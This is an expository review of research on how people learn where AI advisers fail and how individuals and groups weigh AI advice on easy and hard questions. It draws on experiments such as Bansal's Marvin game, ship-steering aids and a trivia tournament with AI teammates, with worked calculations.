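Some patterns of failure are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin classified each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting Marvin's answer when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that worked out the answer, but then they earned nothing.

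The workers could not judge the objects themselves, because the game decided at random what counted as a defect. They could do well only by learning the AI's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Under the game's payoffs, accepting the AI's answer was worthwhile only if it was more than 80% likely to be right.

In the simplest versions, Marvin failed on every object that fitted a rule, such as being a small circle, and on no others. Workers usually learned the rule in pieces. One worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones. That worker made most of their wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter.

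Teams scored higher when the rule was a single combination, such as "red and square", than when it was two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible rules to consider.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that AI systems with the same accuracy can produce different team performance. Their comparison of rules is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they don't report Marvin's accuracy in each experimental condition. If each feature had two equally common values, "red and square" would cover a quarter of the objects and the two-part rule would cover half, so Marvin would fail twice as often. Adding another requirement to a single rule raised scores, which would be expected if the longer rule covered fewer objects.

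Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistently Marvin's failures followed the rule. In some versions, it failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others. Workers learned these patterns, though less easily as the failures became less consistent. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. The share of workers who made the best choice in this version stayed close to half.

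The payoffs may explain part of this result. When Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its answer on one of them earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there, so workers who overruled it every time gave up very little. It was also hard to learn from experience that accepting was the better choice, because by the earlier formula it takes about 204 objects to show that 85% is above the break-even point of 80%.

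If an adviser gets worse as questions get harder, users who can recognise hard questions have a simple rule for where it fails. But such an adviser usually gets some easy questions wrong and some hard ones right, as the AI in the worked example does. It therefore resembles the version of Marvin whose errors workers hardly learned to predict, although the payoffs in other settings may give people more reason to learn.

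People who know where an AI fails may be able to avoid those situations as well as overrule the AI. In a combat game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers made an AI stop attacking in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the flaw could draw enemies out of that area before relying on the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may sometimes make a better teammate than a more capable but complex one. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

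### Telling good advice from bad when the two are mixed

An adviser that is good on easy questions and poor on hard ones is a little like two advisers taking turns. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* tested how people handle two aids of different quality. Students classified easy and difficult shapes as circles or ellipses, with suggestions from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar, and students got feedback after every trial.

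In the first experiment, 36 students used each aid in a separate session of 400 trials and worked unaided in a third session. With the better aid, the students were significantly more accurate after right advice than after wrong advice, but this was not the case with the poorer aid. This suggests they gave the better aid's advice more weight.

In the second experiment, another 36 students saw the two aids and the unaided trials in random order. They were still more accurate on difficult shapes with the better aid than with the poorer one or none. That could happen even if they treated the two aids alike, because the better aid gave correct advice more often. When the researchers separated correct advice from incorrect, they reported that accuracy depended on the shape's difficulty and on whether the advice was correct, but reported no effect of which aid gave it. In their discussion, they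 say more broadly that the aids' reliability had no significant effect on speed or accuracy, which contradicts their first analyses.

Lack of evidence is unlikely to be the reason, since about 16 trials with each aid would be enough to establish a gap between 82% and 50% accuracy. The paper suggests that people may have focused on checking each suggestion instead of tracking how often each aid was right. The aids differed in overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can learn that a single aid gets worse on difficult shapes. That might be harder to learn, because the avatar would stay the same when accuracy fell and people would first have to judge how difficult each shape was.

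### When an update changes the pattern

Someone who asks ten questions a day would need 50 working days, or ten weeks, to ask the 500 questions in the opening calculation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so that person could finish learning one model's limits about when its successor arrived.

An update that raises an AI's average accuracy can still lower the team's accuracy. Suppose a new version of the AI in the worked example is right on 90% of easy questions and 85% of hard ones. When 80% of questions are easy, its average rises from 86% to 89%. But a user who learned to follow the old version only on easy questions, and still does so, now gets 84% right instead of 88%, because the AI is less accurate on easy questions and the user doesn't follow its improved advice on hard ones.

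*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of a second paper by Bansal and colleagues, considers how to update an AI without invalidating what its users have learned. The longer paper measures compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If an update raises a model from 80 right answers in 100 to 85, the new version may keep all 80 of the old right answers or as few as 65, so compatibility can range from 81% to 100%. Bansal and colleagues report that a more accurate but incompatible update can reduce team performance. They recommend training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system.

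A compatible update protects users from new errors, but they still have to discover where it has improved. The user in the example would need to see the new version answer only about nine hard questions to learn that it is more accurate than they are on those. They may never see these answers if they have stopped asking the AI hard questions. Experience with the old version can also slow their learning. If they had already seen it answer 100 hard questions, and they weighted every answer equally, the new version would have to answer more than 40 before the AI's overall average passed their own 60%.

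*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* provides evidence that old experience persists in this way. Participants estimated the proportions of colours in a display, received a recommendation and could then revise their estimate. After the recommendations became less accurate, participants gave them much less weight. When accuracy returned to its earlier level, they gave the recommendations more weight again, but less than at the start.

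People's decisions and their stated trust may recover differently after a period of bad advice. In four experiments reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), a total of 131 people classified images with advice from a simulated AI that became much less accurate for part of the task. Their performance returned to its earlier level after the bad phase, but their ratings of trust and distrust stayed about the same as during it. Telling people beforehand to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice made their performance worse. Both studies changed how often an adviser was right. An update could instead move an adviser's errors to different questions without changing its overall accuracy, and users would then have less reason to suspect a change.

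## Why people lean on advice most when questions are hard

People may follow an adviser on hard questions even when they know it does badly on them, because they are least able to answer those questions themselves. Whether they follow it depends on how they weigh their own uncertainty against their doubts about the adviser.

### Needing an aid and doubting it

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, draw on earlier work by the psychologist Christopher Wickens to describe two opposing ways a harder task can change how people use an automated aid. Because the task feels harder, people think they need the aid more. But the aid also makes more errors, and people who notice them trust it less. This sense of need can be so strong that people follow an aid when they would do better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compared to hanging on to a "concrete life preserver".

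Pharmer and colleagues expected people's need for help on hard problems to outweigh an aid's lower accuracy on them. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters with another ship. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students saw a score after each encounter. In 32 of the encounters, the aid recommended a turn. The safer turn was harder to identify when the ships would have passed close to each other anyway. The researchers made the aid err more often in these harder encounters, and half the students also saw how confident the aid was.

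| Difficulty | Encounters | Aid was right | Confidence shown | Students followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 59% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

The students' doubts about the aid outweighed their need for help, since they followed it less as the encounters got harder. This was partly because they could sometimes tell when a recommendation was wrong. They followed 75.3% of the right recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones. If they had followed 80.6% of right advice and 56.6% of wrong advice at every level of difficulty, they would have followed about 71% of the advice in hard encounters. Spotting individual errors could therefore explain about 10 points of the 16-point fall. But even when the aid was right, students followed it less in hard encounters than in medium ones (p = 0.01), so they seem to have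 become warier of it on hard problems in general.

Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from their scores that the aid was less reliable on hard problems, and so trusted it less on those problems. They asked about trust only once, at the end, so they could not check whether trust fell with difficulty. They also suggest the students may have overestimated their own ability on the hard problems.

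The students' doubt was mild compared with the 41-point fall in the aid's accuracy. They rejected about a fifth of its advice in easy encounters, where it was never wrong. Seeing the aid's confidence figures made no difference to how often they followed its advice, how much they trusted it or how safely they steered, possibly because the figures were a poor guide to its accuracy. They understated its accuracy in easy encounters, overstated it in hard ones, and differed by at most 15 points.

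### Confidence in one's own answer

When people decide whether to follow an adviser, they can only compare how accurate they believe it is with how accurate they believe they are. They may lose confidence in both as questions get harder. If their confidence in themselves falls faster, they will rely on the adviser more.

Dreyfuss and Raux's results on school mathematics suggest that as problems get harder, people's confidence in themselves often falls faster than their confidence in AI. Their participants expected both ChatGPT and a random person to do worse on harder problems, but the drop was much smaller for ChatGPT, so its expected advantage grew from about 5 points to 35. These were beliefs about other people, but anyone who saw themselves the same way would have good reason to use ChatGPT most on the hardest problems, even though they trusted it least on those.

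The dissertation *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* supports the idea that people compare their trust in automation with their confidence in themselves. In its first experiment, participants managed a simulated warehouse with optional automation. Those with higher trust in the automation and lower self-confidence used it more. Making the task harder did not change how much participants used the automation, but it did not lower their self-confidence either, so the comparison had not shifted. In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, use depended on how demanding the task felt to participants. People may therefore need to notice that a task is harder before they change how much they use automation.

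Trust only partly explains how much people rely on advice. In the ship-steering experiment, differences in trust accounted for less than half of the variation in how often students followed the aid. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changes in an aid's reliability affected people's trust more than twice as much as their use of the aid.

Hard questions also make advice more difficult to check. The signal detection model from the worked example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a person believes that the AI is right with probability *p* and combines its answer with their own evidence as well as that belief allows. Their chance of following the AI when it is wrong is

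$$P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}{d'_H} - \frac{d'_H}{2}\right)$$

where *d′_H* is the person's sensitivity and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. As *d′_H* shrinks, the first term grows, so the person needs far more unusual evidence before they will overrule the AI.

In the worked example, the AI is right 86% of the time when four in five questions are easy. If the person treats it as 86% reliable on every question, they overrule 41% of its wrong answers on easy questions but fewer than one in a thousand on hard ones. Their accuracy on hard questions falls from the 60% they would get alone to 50%, the same as the AI's. If they lower their trust to 65% on hard questions, they still follow 83% of the wrong answers there, and their accuracy rises only to about 55%.

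A person might weigh the evidence perfectly except for a wrong belief about how accurate the AI is on hard questions. Their trust would be slightly off on easy questions too, but there they know enough to avoid many of the AI's errors. On hard questions they have little knowledge to fall back on, so the wrong level of trust does much more damage. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people did not reject more answers as questions got harder.

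### Advice from people and from algorithms

The best-known evidence that people rely more on advice when a task is hard is now in doubt. It comes from a paper about human advisers, Gino and Moore's *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*, which appeared as a working paper in 2006 and in a journal in 2007. According to CXO Advisory, the advice in its two experiments came from other participants, who generally knew no more than the person they were advising, so the best strategy was to average the two opinions whether the task was easy or hard. Gino and Moore reported that people gave the advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they received it automatically or had to ask for it.

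Moore no longer vouches for these results. In a November 2024 note on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers, he says he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. He never had the raw data. He also says that a replication failed to confirm the results and that he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

Better evidence comes from three preregistered experiments with 1,500 people by Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and then gave a second estimate. The researchers described the advice either as the work of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or as the average guess of 5,000 people. They measured how far each person moved towards it:

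$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice about 13 percentage points more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the algorithm's advice about 17 points more. This effect of difficulty was much larger than the one the paper emphasises, the algorithm's extra influence on hard photographs. People were less accurate and less confident on the hard photographs, which gave them good reason to rely on advice. All the advice in the first two experiments was exactly right, so they were right to rely on it more.

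In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number, which makes it more relevant to an adviser that makes mistakes. On easy photographs, people gave accurate advice about 11 points more weight than inflated advice. Judging from the published coefficients, this difference seems to have disappeared on hard photographs, though Bogert and colleagues say only that people responded to difficulty and quality together. If that reading is right, people relied more on advice when the photographs were hard but could no longer tell good advice from bad.

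Other studies disagree about whether difficulty makes algorithms in particular more attractive. Bogert and colleagues cite one that found no effect and another in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Their own results need not conflict with those from the ship-steering experiment, because the students steering ships saw a score after every encounter and could learn that the aid failed on hard ones. Bogert and colleagues' participants had no errors to notice in the first two experiments. People's doubts about an adviser can offset their greater need for advice on hard questions only when they find out that the adviser is wrong.

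### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who cannot answer a question can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes how often people do so. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people would find hard and that would rarely appear in online text, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

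In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask it declined only 3%. In another, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments, when people weren't paid for correct answers, they got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it.

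In that experiment, people working without the AI had an average confidence of 29.6, close to their accuracy of 28%. With the AI, they were right only 10% of the time but more than twice as confident. They also answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given.

Three of the experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. In one of these experiments, the screen reminded them of this rule at every question:

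| Result | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Payment made people more careful. Those with access to the AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 without payment, and they gave more right answers. But the rates in the table imply that they still lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without the AI. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when people had AI advice, but they found no significant difference in any of the three experiments.

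Advice can have this effect even when people do not seek it out. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. Unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of the questions when they saw the AI's answer and 35% when they did not.

The researchers picked questions that their model would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about the usual effect of AI advice. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments also included no easy questions for comparison, so they don't show that people lean on AI more as difficulty rises.

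Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI was not sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Someone who has usually found AI right about films has some reason to believe it about the colour of a turtle. A confidence of 76 in an unchecked answer about such an obscure detail is harder to defend. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

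An earlier experiment with professionals shows that people can also follow wrong advice on a task they could do themselves. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues designed a business case to be too hard for GPT-4, then a leading model, and gave it to management consultants, who had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. The right answer was reached by 84.5% of those working without AI, 70% of those given only GPT-4, and 60% of those also given a short introduction to using it.

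The case was hard for the AI but not especially hard for the consultants, so lack of ability does not explain why so many of them got it wrong. GPT-4's limits in 2023 do not show how current models would handle such a case. The result is still relevant to any adviser that struggles with different tasks than its users do, because people may see no reason to doubt its advice on a task they find manageable.

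### Using a good aid too little

People can lean on an aid most when questions are hard and still use it too little. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) asked students whether moving dots on a screen were drifting left or right. The researchers told the students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays, which was true. In one experiment, 162 students could press a key to see the algorithm's recommendation after a one-second delay. Students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays. On hard ones, those who practised without the algorithm were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the best plan was to ask for help on every hard display and no easy ones.

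The students knew when they needed help but asked for it too rarely. They requested the recommendation on only 8% of easy displays. On hard displays, they requested it 40% of the time if they had practised on hard displays and 30% if they had practised only on easy ones. Overall, the students got 61% of the hard displays right, nine percentage points lower than if they had always requested the recommendation and followed it.

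In two earlier experiments, the recommendation appeared automatically on some trials. It was again right 70% of the time, but students were right on only about 60% of the hard trials where it appeared. The shortfall therefore occurs even when students don't have to press a key to see the recommendation. It also occurs in more than one task, since one of these experiments used mammograms instead of dots.

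Liang and colleagues suggest that some students may have wanted to practise the difficult displays and used the algorithm only when completely lost. Summaries of their performance had no clear overall effect on their requests for advice, perhaps because students used the summaries to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

A ship-detection task gave a similar result. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), participants had to identify which of six ships was hostile and which of two hostile behaviours it was showing. In earlier studies, people had done this correctly about half the time without help. An aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship made people faster and more accurate, but they still did worse than they could have. *Leaving money on the table* attributes such shortfalls partly to people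 not increasing their use of an aid enough as a task gets harder.

Whether people rely on an adviser too much or too little depends on how accurate it is at each level of difficulty. Students in Liang and colleagues' study asked for help at least four times as often on hard displays as on easy ones, which was still too seldom because the algorithm stayed 70% accurate. If it had been right on only half of the hard displays, the same requests would have been a waste of time. People who lean on advice because they feel unsure are reacting to how hard they find the question, which is not by itself evidence of how likely the adviser is to get it right.

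### Knowing one's own accuracy

If people compare an adviser with themselves, misjudging their own accuracy can mislead them as much as misjudging the adviser's. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each one was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

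People were right 65.5% of the time without the AI, and its help raised this by 6.9 percentage points. The benefit was larger for people whose average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those whose confidence matched their accuracy better by one standard deviation gained about 1.4 points more, a fifth of the average benefit. People who did poorly alone but judged their own ability accurately gained the most, nearly 10 points.

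In a study by Caplin and colleagues, almost 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong. Even with the AI's help, 68% of people did worse than they would have by copying it every time. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's help but not people's self-knowledge, so some other trait that goes with self-knowledge could explain part of the difference. Adjusting for scores on a reasoning test left the result almost unchanged.

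Overconfidence may also keep people from asking for advice at all. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), reports that overconfident people ask for less advice from both humans and AI. But on hard tasks people may also underrate themselves relative to others. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) proposes that the tendency to feel better than average at some tasks and worse than average at others helps explain how difficulty affects the use of automation. People can make both errors at once. Someone who answers half of a set of hard questions correctly may believe that they got 60% right and that most other people, or an AI, would do better still.

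Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence directly. In the first of three studies, people predicted incomes, and mismatches between their confidence and accuracy were associated with more errors in their final decisions. The second study left out the AI and compared three ways of improving the match: asking people to consider why the opposite answer might be right, asking them to treat their answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both improved the match, though people found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

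They measured the match with expected calibration error, which groups a person's answers by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

where *n_m* is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. This is a stricter test than Caplin and colleagues' main measure, which compares only the overall averages. Suppose someone is 90% sure of half their answers and gets 80% of those right, and is 60% sure of the other half and gets 70% right. Their average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so they look perfect on the overall measure. Their expected calibration error is 10 points. This matters for hard questions, because a person could be right about their average and still be badly mistaken about how they do on the hard ones.

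In the third study, where people worked with an AI, correcting their self-confidence improved their performance. It made them less likely to reject right advice, but no less likely to accept wrong advice. One would expect this if most of them had been overconfident, since people who become less sure of themselves tend to accept more advice, whether right or wrong.

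## How groups weigh an AI adviser

Juries, hiring panels and medical teams make decisions together. When a group has an AI adviser, its members must decide how much weight to give the AI and one another, and they may disagree about where the AI fails.

### Who knows what

People who work together for long enough learn who is good at what and take their questions to the right person. Psychologists call this shared knowledge transactive memory. Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues (2022) review the research on it in *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* and report that groups with a better-developed transactive memory perform better. An AI can be part of this memory if the group learns what to ask it.

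Researchers often use an influence matrix to summarise who listens to whom in a group. Each member divides 100 points among everyone in the group, including themselves, according to how much each person shaped that member's final answers. Each member's points form one row of the matrix.

Askarisichani and colleagues used this method in experiments where groups of four answered questions on subjects such as history and science. Every member had an AI agent, and the agents differed in accuracy. Members answered alone, then saw one another's answers and discussed them by chat. They could consult an AI before the group submitted its answer, and they learned the right answer after every round. Every few questions, they divided their points among the people in the group and separately rated the accuracy of each AI.

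Groups gave more influence to members who were more accurate, but also to those who were more confident. Members who did badly were worse at recognising the experts. Groups also used the AIs too rarely to learn how good each one was. They could consult an AI when they were unsure, so they probably saw the AIs answer mainly hard questions.

If a group includes an AI in its matrix, the points can understate the AI's influence. In the standard model of how opinions change during discussion, person *i*'s opinion after each round is

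$$x_i(k+1) = (1-w_{ii})\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k) + w_{ii}\,x_i(0)$$

where *x_i(k)* is the opinion after *k* rounds and *w_ij* is the share of points that *i* gives to *j*. Suppose three people each give 20 points to an AI whose answer never changes, 10 to themselves and 35 to each of the others. Once their opinions settle, the AI's answer makes up 64% of the average opinion, because each person also absorbs it second-hand from the other two. If they gave 40 points to themselves and 20 to each of the others, the AI's share would be only 23%.

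The larger problem is that a matrix has only one number for each source. Askarisichani and colleagues point out that a group can estimate expertise reliably from past results if expertise is stationary, meaning it stays the same from one question to the next. An adviser that is right on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones breaks this assumption. A group could keep separate ratings for easy and hard questions, but it would need many more results to estimate them.

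### What deference costs a group

Suppose three people are each as accurate as the person in the earlier worked example, 80% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and make their errors independently. If each is right with probability *h*, their majority is right with probability

$$h^3 + 3h^2(1-h)$$

which gives 89.6% on easy questions and 64.8% on hard ones. If two of them adopt the AI's answer, it always wins the vote, and the group is exactly as accurate as the AI.

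| How the group decides | Easy | Hard | Overall, if 80% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 89.6% | 64.8% | 84.6% |
| One member adopts the AI's answer | 94.4% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Two or three members adopt it | 95.0% | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| AI on easy questions, majority on hard ones | 95.0% | 64.8% | 89.0% |

Deferring to the AI raises the group's overall score from 84.6% to 86% but lowers its score on hard questions by about 15 points. A group that tracked only its overall score would see no reason to stop deferring. A three-member group would also benefit from having exactly one member who copies the AI, since the other two can then outvote that member.

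A group of three should be slower to defer to the AI than one person should. The single person in the earlier example should prefer the AI's answer to their own on every question once more than 40% of questions are easy, but the group should do so only once more than 73% are easy.

A group can do better still by giving the AI a weighted vote alongside the three people. If errors are independent, the best weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is proportional to

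$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A group of three people dividing 100 points of weight among themselves and the AI should give the AI 41 points and each person about 20 on easy questions, but give the AI none and each person a third of the points on hard ones. A group that knew only the average accuracies, 86% for the AI and 76% for each person, would give the AI 34 points and each person 22.

With those fixed weights, the group follows the AI unless all three people disagree with it. This rule is the best one for easy questions, where the group is 96.8% accurate. On hard questions the group is 57.6% accurate, seven points lower than if it ignored the AI. Its overall accuracy is 89.0%, compared with 90.4% if it adjusted the weights for difficulty. When 70% of questions are hard, the gap between fixed and adjusted weights grows from 1.4 points to 5.

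Real groups gain less from voting because people often make the same mistakes. If all three members always made the same mistakes, their majority would be no more accurate than one person. Deferring to the AI would then raise the group's accuracy by 15 points on easy questions and lower it by only 10 on hard ones.

### An AI that knows only part of the answer

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams can use an adviser with limited knowledge. They gave 81 teams a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has some information that everyone shares and some that nobody else has. The best option becomes clear only when members pool what they know, but teams often fail because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

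One experiment compared human-only teams with teams that had an AI based on ChatGPT. Teams whose AI held the relevant knowledge centrally made more accurate decisions than the human-only teams. When the AI's knowledge was incomplete, like that of the human members, teams did no better than the human-only teams, mistrusted the AI more and spent more of their effort criticising it. The experiment varied what the AI knew, not how hard the decision was, but it suggests that a team may get little from a partly useful AI even though the AI has something to add.

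### Groups compared with individuals

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with people working alone. Online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that several American states have used. After practising with feedback, 93 people judged six cases alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed each case by chat until they agreed.

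| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Overreliance (wrong advice adopted) | 53% | 68% |
| Underreliance (right advice rejected) | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases, the accuracy groups gained when it was right was mostly offset by their losses when it was wrong. The remaining difference in accuracy between groups and individuals could easily be chance (p = 0.45). If people followed the adviser from the opening example at the same rates, groups would be about 12 percentage points more accurate than individuals on easy questions and one point less accurate on hard ones.

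Chiang and colleagues found in the chat logs that some groups used the AI as a tiebreaker. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This habit may explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Of the 92 groups, 43 had only two members, because others had dropped out or been inactive. If each member sided with the AI as often as people working alone did, groups of three went with the majority, and pairs that disagreed always went with the AI, then groups would match the AI 74% of the time, with 65% overreliance and 23% underreliance. These figures are very close to the observed ones, so groups need not have trusted the AI more than individuals did.

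The experiment did not manipulate question difficulty, but difficulty matters a good deal to a group that uses an AI to settle disagreements. Two people with the accuracies in the worked example disagree on 32% of easy questions and 48% of hard ones. The AI's answer therefore decides the outcome more often on hard questions, where it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

Discussion also affected confidence. People working alone were less confident when they went against the AI, while groups showed no similar drop. When they rejected wrong advice, groups rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals.

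### Delegation and adoption in a trivia tournament

Teams of experts can use AI advice far better than this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two tournaments held for nine teams of experienced trivia players, 23 people in all. Each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16. Competitors had built these AIs on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. The AIs' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

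The tournaments separated delegation to an AI from adoption of its answer after review, two decisions that most experiments don't study together. On "tossup" questions, an AI could buzz in and answer by itself, so the team had to decide in advance whether to let it. On "bonus" questions, the team gave its own answer, saw both AIs' answers and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

Teams stopped delegating to an AI by muting it for the rest of a game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and teams captured 79% of the gain they would have had with perfect foresight. But they muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted too late in 73% of cases, often after the AI had already lost them points. In the other 18%, they muted too early, by about ten questions out of 20.

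One strange mistake could lead a team to mute an AI. An AI heard the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it. Muting applies the same level of trust to every question, so it also silences the AI on those it would have got right. Each game had a theme, however, and teams muted more on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that would let people switch an AI off by topic or difficulty.

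Teams did better when deciding whether to adopt the AIs' answers. Their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. After seeing the AIs' answers, teams were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. Trivia may suit this kind of teamwork unusually well, because players who cannot recall an answer may recognise it when they see it.

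The teams relied little on the AIs' reputations, which an influence matrix would record. Gor and colleagues studied 682 cases in which a team revised its answer and had to choose between different answers, at least one of which was right. Teams went with an answer that both AIs gave in 55% of these cases and relied on their own knowledge in 34%. They cited an AI's reputation in 13 cases, or 2%, and chose correctly in nine of them. When teams relied on the AIs' agreement, they were right every time, but this overstates how reliable agreement is, because the analysis left out cases where everyone was wrong.

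### Questions that were hard for one side

Gor and colleagues measured difficulty separately for people and AIs, though they did not vary it at random. People were more accurate by over 20 percentage points on 11% of the bonus questions, and AIs were more accurate by that margin on 45%. Another 18% were hard for both, with accuracy below 40% for each, and the remaining 26% were balanced. A team that distrusted the AIs whenever a question felt hard would often have rejected good advice. The question writers had aimed to expose different weaknesses in people and AIs, so the mismatch may be smaller on ordinary questions.

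Teams seemed to learn which AI to believe. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' success rate in finding the right answer rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament, with the clearest improvement on the hardest questions. Practice may not be the only reason, because weaker teams dropped out before the playoffs, the themes changed between rounds, and the playoff rules gave teams a better chance of getting the AIs they wanted.

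### When one AI confirms a wrong answer

The teams rarely misused advice. When they started with a wrong answer, they failed to adopt a right one from an AI 3.9% of the time, and when they started with a right answer, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. They rarely switched partly because at least one of the two AIs usually agreed with their right answer. When neither did, teams abandoned it 12.9% of the time.

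Underreliance was much higher when one AI confirmed the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, with teams keeping the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. This figure comes from only 31 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from just under half to about 80%. The version that Gor and colleagues published in July 2026 gives 60.7%. Still, these 31 cases accounted for about half of all the underreliance in the study. Confident teams kept the wrong answer most often, in 17 of 21 cases.

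Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but sticking with a confirmed answer was usually a good policy. Their counts imply at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one AI agreed and the other did not. That is about six times as many as the 31 in which the confirmed answer was wrong and the other AI was right. (The counts deserve some caution, since the cases where teams began right and those where they began wrong add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study.)

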